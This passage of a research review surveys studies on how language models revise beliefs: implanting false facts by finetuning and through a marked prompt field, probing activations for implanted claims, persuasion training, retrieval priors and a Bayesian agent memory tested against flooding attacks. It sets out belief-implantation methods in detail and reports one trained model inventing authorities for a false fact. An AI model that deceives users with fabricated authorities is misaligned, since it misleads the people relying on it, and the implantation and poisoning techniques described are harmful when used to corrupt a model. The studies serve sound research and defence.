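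Egregious claims were the exception. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. No single degree of belief predicts both responses. This brittleness could come from the claim's low prior or from how much of the model's other knowledge conflicts with it. The law of gravity is close to the centre of Quine's web of belief, while very little depends on Dustin Johnson's career. Both factors vary together across the four grades, so the experiment cannot separate them.

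### Longer reasoning and internal signs of belief

Slocum and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning would lead Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, to reject six implanted falsehoods from the three less plausible grades. They told it to think critically and look for contradictions, and lengthened its reasoning in four ways, up to about 1,200 tokens. None of these methods consistently weakened the belief. In one case the model's reasoning cited 350°F as the usual advice for cakes, compared it with 450°F, and settled on 450°F. The model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning. Beyond 1,200 tokens it only repeated itself, so the test does not cover models that can reason productively for much longer.

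A probe trained on activations from ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for prompted models, even though they had abandoned those claims under pressure. A model may therefore still be easily persuaded to abandon a claim that such a probe classifies as true.

The researchers then ran a harder test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, added 20 facts that they had not implanted, and trained probes specifically to separate true from false. Each probe was trained on 59 of these topics and tested on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but often failed on the most plausible ones. When the model had learned from documents, they missed every false claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier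 events.

A probe can distinguish an implanted claim from other claims even if the model believes it. The synthetic documents contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of that style. To guard against this, Slocum and colleagues included the implanted true claims, which also came from synthetic documents.

### Recalled, labelled fictional and dropped

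A model may learn an implausible claim and then reject it while reasoning. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to use new facts as steps in answering other questions. For example, after learning that a company has a new chief executive, the model should be able to give the slogan of the company that person runs.

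They gave one copy of the model, the teacher, a background story that explained the new fact, and recorded its answers to such questions. They then trained another copy, the student, to give the same answers, mostly without seeing the story. In one version the student learned only from the teacher's final answers, and in another it also learned from the teacher's written reasoning.

Some of the new facts were realistic changes, such as a new chief executive. Others were random substitutions, such as Swedish as the official language of Japan. The table shows the percentage of questions that the student answered correctly when it had to combine a new fact with other knowledge:

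| New facts and training | Answers at once | Reasons step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic, trained on answers only | 93.8 | 94.4 |
| Random, trained on answers only | 89.0 | 43.6 |
| Random, trained on reasoning too | – | 83.0 |

With the random facts, reasoning halved the score. In one example, the model recalled from its training that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, called this fictional, and returned to its earlier belief. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the facts' implausibility, because step-by-step reasoning makes the conflict with the model's earlier knowledge explicit, and the model then falls back on that knowledge.

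That is a reasonable explanation of the results from Gao and colleagues' own method, since the model still recalled the realistic facts when it reasoned. It can't explain every failure of this kind, because when they used AlphaEdit to insert the realistic facts, direct recall fell from 96.5 per cent to 17.5 per cent once the model reasoned. On the random facts, Llama 3.1 70B's score fell far less than Qwen's, from 84.8 to 78.3 per cent. They note that Llama is less able to produce long chains of reasoning, so the conflict may have been less likely to come up in its reasoning.

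Slocum and colleagues had found that the same Qwen model rarely abandoned an implanted belief when it reasoned about it. Differences in training probably explain much of the gap between the two results. Slocum and colleagues implanted one claim at a time, using thousands of documents that described its causes and consequences and attributed it to apparent authorities. Gao and colleagues inserted all their facts together, and the student model that learned only from final answers never saw an example of reasoning from those facts.

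How a fact was presented to the teacher also mattered. When Gao and colleagues replaced the stories with bare statements, the teacher sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it had to accept the user's fact even though it conflicted with reality. A student trained on that reasoning learned to treat the fact as a temporary assumption, which in Bratman's terms means taking it for granted in a context without believing it.

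A model fails these experiments if it drops an edit, even when it is right to do so because the edit is false, as with the claim that Japan's official language is Swedish. A careful agent ought to compare a new claim with everything else it knows. But the same habit would make a model reject a surprising truth, as Gemini 3 did with the date. Training a model to reason from its edits regardless makes it less resistant to surprising truths, but also removes a useful check on false claims.

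### A model that believes one part of its prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new round of training for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a specially marked field of its system prompt. In effect, they wanted it to satisfy the success postulate only for claims in that field.

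They generated about 10,000 false facts and hundreds of documents for most of them. Each training example began with a fact in the marked field, followed by a document written as if that fact were true. For the false fact that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had vanished, the document might be an essay mourning its loss. They also included true facts, so that the model would not learn to associate the field with falsehood. Other examples were ordinary conversations in which the field was empty or irrelevant.

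They then tested Qwen3-8B on facts it had not seen in training. On simple questions, the original model met their standard for belief in 9 per cent of its responses. After training on 100 facts the rate was 65 per cent, and after 10,000 it was 86 per cent. The rate rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of facts.

They used a strict and unusual standard, counting a response only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on the fact 30 per cent of the time but met the full standard only 8 per cent of the time. Training on 40 facts raised these figures to 57 and 32 per cent. Part of the rise in measured belief therefore comes from models no longer citing the prompt.

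This makes sense if the goal is to imitate ordinary knowledge, which people and models usually use without naming a source. But it makes belief revision harder. A model that can trace a claim to its prompt can lower its confidence in the claim if the prompt proves unreliable, an option it loses once it has absorbed the claim as its own knowledge. One trained model invented authorities to support a false fact and dismissed the true one as out of date.

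Beliefs about events after the end of the training data had been the easiest to implant with documents. But they were among the hardest to implant through the prompt, because the model had no memories of such events and so attributed the beliefs to the prompt.

The new beliefs were also weaker when challenged. The researchers asked each model about a fact, asked whether it was sure, and then told it that authoritative references stated the opposite. The model with the marked field kept its belief more often than a model that had only read the claim in its prompt, but less often than a model trained on thousands of documents about that one fact.

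Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to train the model to act on the fact without naming its source. The belief rate rose again and matched that of document training on some tests. They point out that the model may simply have learned not to mention the prompt, so they also examined its activations with a Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations in the middle of a model into the words they make more likely. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained models they were about as rare as when a model recalls a true one.

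That is some evidence that the training really changed what the model treats as true. However, the trained models also produced fewer such words for false statements outside the marked field, so the training may have weakened their ability to recognize false statements in general. Models trained with the older method, on documents about a single false fact, became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river, while the model with the marked field kept most of this ability.

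### What an edit should change

A developer who implants the belief that gravity follows an inverse cube law must also decide whether the Earth's year would change in length or something else would keep it the same. Otherwise, the model has to work it out. Slocum and colleagues handled this by describing the whole imagined world in advance. That works for one claim, but the developer then does most of the belief revision.

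*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), by Hase and colleagues, had already argued that researchers were treating such edits too casually as belief revision. It compares model editing with belief revision in a rational Bayesian agent and sets out 12 open problems. Some concern how to define the task, since it is often unclear what else should change when one belief does. Others concern how to test whether the revised beliefs are coherent, apply in new situations and have an appropriate level of confidence. The rest concern whether a language model has editable beliefs at all, or is better understood as a database or a simulator of many agents.

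The tests of belief depth answer part of this critique, because they check whether a new belief affects the model's answers to related questions, but they do not address confidence. Slocum and colleagues counted it as a success when a model defended its false claim against every argument. A Bayesian who had learned the same claim from documents would become less sure of it after hearing good counterarguments, so deep belief in this sense can come close to dogmatism.

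A developer also has to know which claims are true before implanting them, so implanting beliefs doesn't help with reports the model encounters after training. The model needs a better way of updating to handle those.

### Copying an ideal reasoner

One way to teach updating is to show a model how a Bayesian would answer, which Qiu and colleagues (2026) call Bayesian teaching. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined what this training had changed inside models that Qiu and colleagues had trained.

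The models' task was to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, a user chose from three flights that differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user had a fixed weight for each feature (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) and always chose the flight with the highest weighted total. The model guessed which flight the user would choose, then learned the actual choice.

An ideal assistant gives every possible set of weights *θ* a probability. After each round it multiplies that probability by the chance that a user with those weights would have made the observed choice *c* from the options *O*:

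$$P(\theta \mid \text{rounds } 1 \text{ to } i) \propto P(c_i \mid O_i, \theta) \times P(\theta \mid \text{rounds } 1 \text{ to } i-1)$$

The ideal assistant then recommends the flight with the highest expected total. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma-2 9B to give the ideal assistant's recommendations, including the mistaken ones, and another to give the user's actual choices.

Even when the correct answers are available, a model can probably learn more easily from ideal guesses. Suppose a user picks a flight that is both the cheapest and the only direct one, and then has to choose between a cheap flight with two stops and an expensive direct one. Nobody could know from the first choice which of these the user will prefer. The correct answer in such a case depends partly on information the assistant doesn't have, while the ideal guess depends only on the evidence.

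The model trained on ideal guesses agreed with the ideal assistant 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the model trained on correct answers. The original model was close to chance, at about a third. This measure favours a model that learned from the ideal assistant, but the two trained models also made different mistakes. When the model trained on ideal guesses disagreed with the ideal assistant, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to the assistant's second choice and 17 per cent to its third. When the model trained on correct answers disagreed, it gave them 48 and 26 per cent. The order of the evidence did not affect either model's accuracy, whereas the models in Kawada and Kellis's experiments gave later reports more weight.

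Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to read each model's beliefs about the user from its activations. They then replaced part of the activations with those typical of a different belief. The model trained on ideal guesses usually changed its recommendation when it should have, with 77 per cent accuracy. The other model's accuracy was 52 per cent, little better than chance.

They also used an ordinary program to calculate the best recommendation from the beliefs they had read from the activations. For the model trained on correct answers, this raised agreement with the ideal assistant from 69 to 78 per cent. The model therefore held information about the user that it did not fully use, as Llama did when it failed to apply its own check to a sum. For the model trained on ideal guesses, agreement rose only from 84 to 86 per cent. It already used nearly all the information that the probes could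 find, so its remaining errors came mostly from imperfect beliefs.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested only this task, and leave open whether other kinds of inference show the same pattern. The users always choose what they most prefer, apart from the random choices in some tests, so the model never has to decide whether someone is lying or mistaken, which is the hardest part of judging testimony. A model could learn to infer travellers' preferences very well and still accept a false answer from anyone who claims to have a calculator.

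### Learning when to give way

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models both to keep a right answer when someone argued for a wrong one and to give up a wrong answer when someone argued for the right one. They compared this with training on either skill alone, using a balanced mix of questions where the persuader was right and questions where the persuader was wrong.

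Models trained only to resist persuasion became better at rejecting wrong answers but lost much of their ability to accept right ones, while models trained only to accept persuasion had the opposite problem. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy. These results fit the later finding that sycophancy and useful updating depend on some of the same weights. They suggest that a developer who trains against one error needs to include examples of the other.

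Balanced training also helped when a strong Llama model discussed questions with a weaker one. The team did well whichever model went first, while under the other forms of training its accuracy depended on the order.

A balanced set of examples may teach a model something false about the world. If half of the objections in training are right, a model that can't judge an objection on its merits will do best by assuming that half of all objections are right. Training on any fixed mixture builds in a prior for how reliable objections are, which may not be the prior users need.

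### Stating how often the documents are right

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, let the developer state that prior for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. In May 2024, a search engine of this type advised people to put glue in pizza sauce because it had relied on a joke in an online forum. Developers usually handle conflicts between a document and a model's knowledge with a fixed rule, such as always following the document.

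Suppose that a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, and that a model's own knowledge is right 60 per cent of the time. Always relying on that knowledge scores 0.2 on average, whatever the documents are like. If a proportion π of the documents is right, always following them scores

$$\pi - (1 - \pi) = 2\pi - 1$$

This is 0.8 when 90 per cent of documents are right, but −0.4 when only 30 per cent are. Following the documents is better if π is above 0.6 and worse if it is below. Pham and Tran prove that the score of any rule that ignores π, however complicated, changes linearly with π, and that a system that knows π can always do at least as well.

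They also show why a model can't settle a conflict with a document by measuring how strongly it disagrees. AdaCAD, an existing method, gives a document more influence when reading it changes the model's predictions more. In their experiments, this measure was higher for wrong documents than for right ones. But among the wrong documents it was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367), so it didn't indicate whether the model's answer was reliable. When the model knew the answer and the document was wrong, the model answered wrongly 70 per cent of the time with AdaCAD and 20 per cent without it.

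Their own system leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adds two small trained programs. The model first writes notes on what it knows about the question, once in the ordinary way and five more times with some randomness. A note that appears in all six runs is more likely to be knowledge than a guess. One of the programs estimates how reliable each note is, and the model then sets out what the documents say and what it knows. The other program gives each candidate answer a probability, which it learned to do on examples where a quarter of the contexts were fully correct. If the developer states a different proportion π, the system adjusts the odds on any answer that comes from the documents:

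$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{0.25/0.75}$$

For example, an answer with a probability of 40 per cent rises to 86 per cent if the developer says that three quarters of the documents are right, and falls to 18 per cent if the developer says that one in ten are. The system gives an answer only if that answer's probability is above 50 per cent.

Pham and Tran tested this on questions about facts in a public database, with versions of the context that were right, incomplete, wrong or mixed. They scored each system by its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. With a Qwen model, their system scored 45.3 and the best existing method scored 29.4. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5.

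The benefits only partly carried over to other questions. On *ClashEval*, where 89 per cent of the documents contained an altered answer, the Llama version beat several methods by 11 to 26 points, but a method that ignored the documents and declined to answer most questions did better. The system had also become badly overconfident, giving an average probability of 49 per cent to answers that were right 18 per cent of the time, although stating a higher or lower prior still moved its answers in the right direction. On questions about housing law, where the Qwen model was wrong 60 per cent of the time, the system scored 2.0 and the plain model 11.4. A prior for the documents helps only if the model has some knowledge of its own to weigh against them.

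The developer also has to know roughly how often the documents are right. This is easier to find out than whether a particular document is right, because the developer can check a sample. But using a single proportion for every source gives a forum joke the same prior as a government page.

### A memory with a separate weight for each source

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes Nous, a memory system that can distinguish between sources. A program stores probabilities outside the language model and updates them by Bayes' rule. An entry for a person's employer might give Sarvam AI 87 per cent, Google 8 per cent and "unknown" 5 per cent. A company new to the memory starts with a small probability instead of zero, as Cromwell's rule requires, and entries that nobody has confirmed for a long time drift back towards uncertainty.

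Suppose a new message says the person works at Google. If the memory's update rule treats messages as 99 per cent reliable, with errors spread evenly over the other options, the probability of Google rises from 8 to 95 per cent. If the same rule treats this source as only 60 per cent reliable, the probability rises to 21 per cent, and Sarvam AI remains the best guess at 75 per cent.

On a set of ordinary long conversations, the Bayesian memory was no more accurate than one that kept only the latest statement, because people in such conversations seldom contradict themselves or pass on unreliable reports. On a test that Singh built from contradictory and outdated statements, the Bayesian memory scored 100, compared with 67 for keeping the latest statement and 90 for a language model that read all the stored messages. This shows that the method works under the conditions it was designed for,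 but not how often real conversations meet them.

The program at first estimated a message's reliability from its wording, so "I think" counted for less than a flat statement. This is easy to exploit, since a confidently worded false message received a reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore added a separate score for the message's source and used the lower of the two, so confident wording could not raise a message above the level its source allowed. An attack that flooded the memory with false messages never succeeded, although it always succeeded against simpler memories.

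Singh describes this protection as limited. Enough messages from a distrusted source could still overcome any belief if the memory counts each one as slight, independent evidence. A summary of an untrusted web page may also receive the score of the trusted assistant that wrote it. Preventing this requires a record of everything that contributed to each message, which Singh discusses but has not built.

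### Keeping priors up to date during research

A model may have to update when no one is giving testimony. AutoDiscovery, a research system, proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests each one by running a program. It looks for results that surprise a language model. To measure surprise, it asks the model several times how likely a hypothesis is, scores the answers from 0 for "definitely false" to 1 for "definitely true", and compares the average before and after the test.

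Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, noticed that the system ignored its earlier discoveries each time it asked for the prior. It could therefore count the same finding as surprising more than once. For example, after finding that smokers in the data died younger, it might count it as another discovery that non-smokers lived longer. Experts in neuroscience and social science reviewed results that the system had counted as surprising and judged that earlier findings were already relevant to 30 and 25 per cent of them, respectively.

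Agarwal and colleagues updated the priors without changing any weights. Before asking for a prior, they put the 25 most similar earlier findings into the prompt. In runs of 200 hypotheses, this reduced the number of surprises from about 85 to 53. Supplying every earlier finding worked slightly less well and used far more text.

Better priors alone did not improve the research. When the researchers rewarded the system only for results that remained surprising after the update, it found no more of them than before. They then changed how it chose hypotheses. It now skipped hypotheses on which earlier findings had already shifted the model's belief, and favoured those least like any it had tested. This produced 31 per cent more results that remained surprising, on average across five datasets ranging from archaeology to mortgage lending.

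The procedure assumes that the test program's result is correct. The reward is highest when the program supports a hypothesis that the model had considered absurd. But a programming error would produce the same pattern, and the more implausible the hypothesis was, the more likely it is that an error explains the result. A system that searches for surprises therefore has more reason than most to repeat a test before accepting the result.
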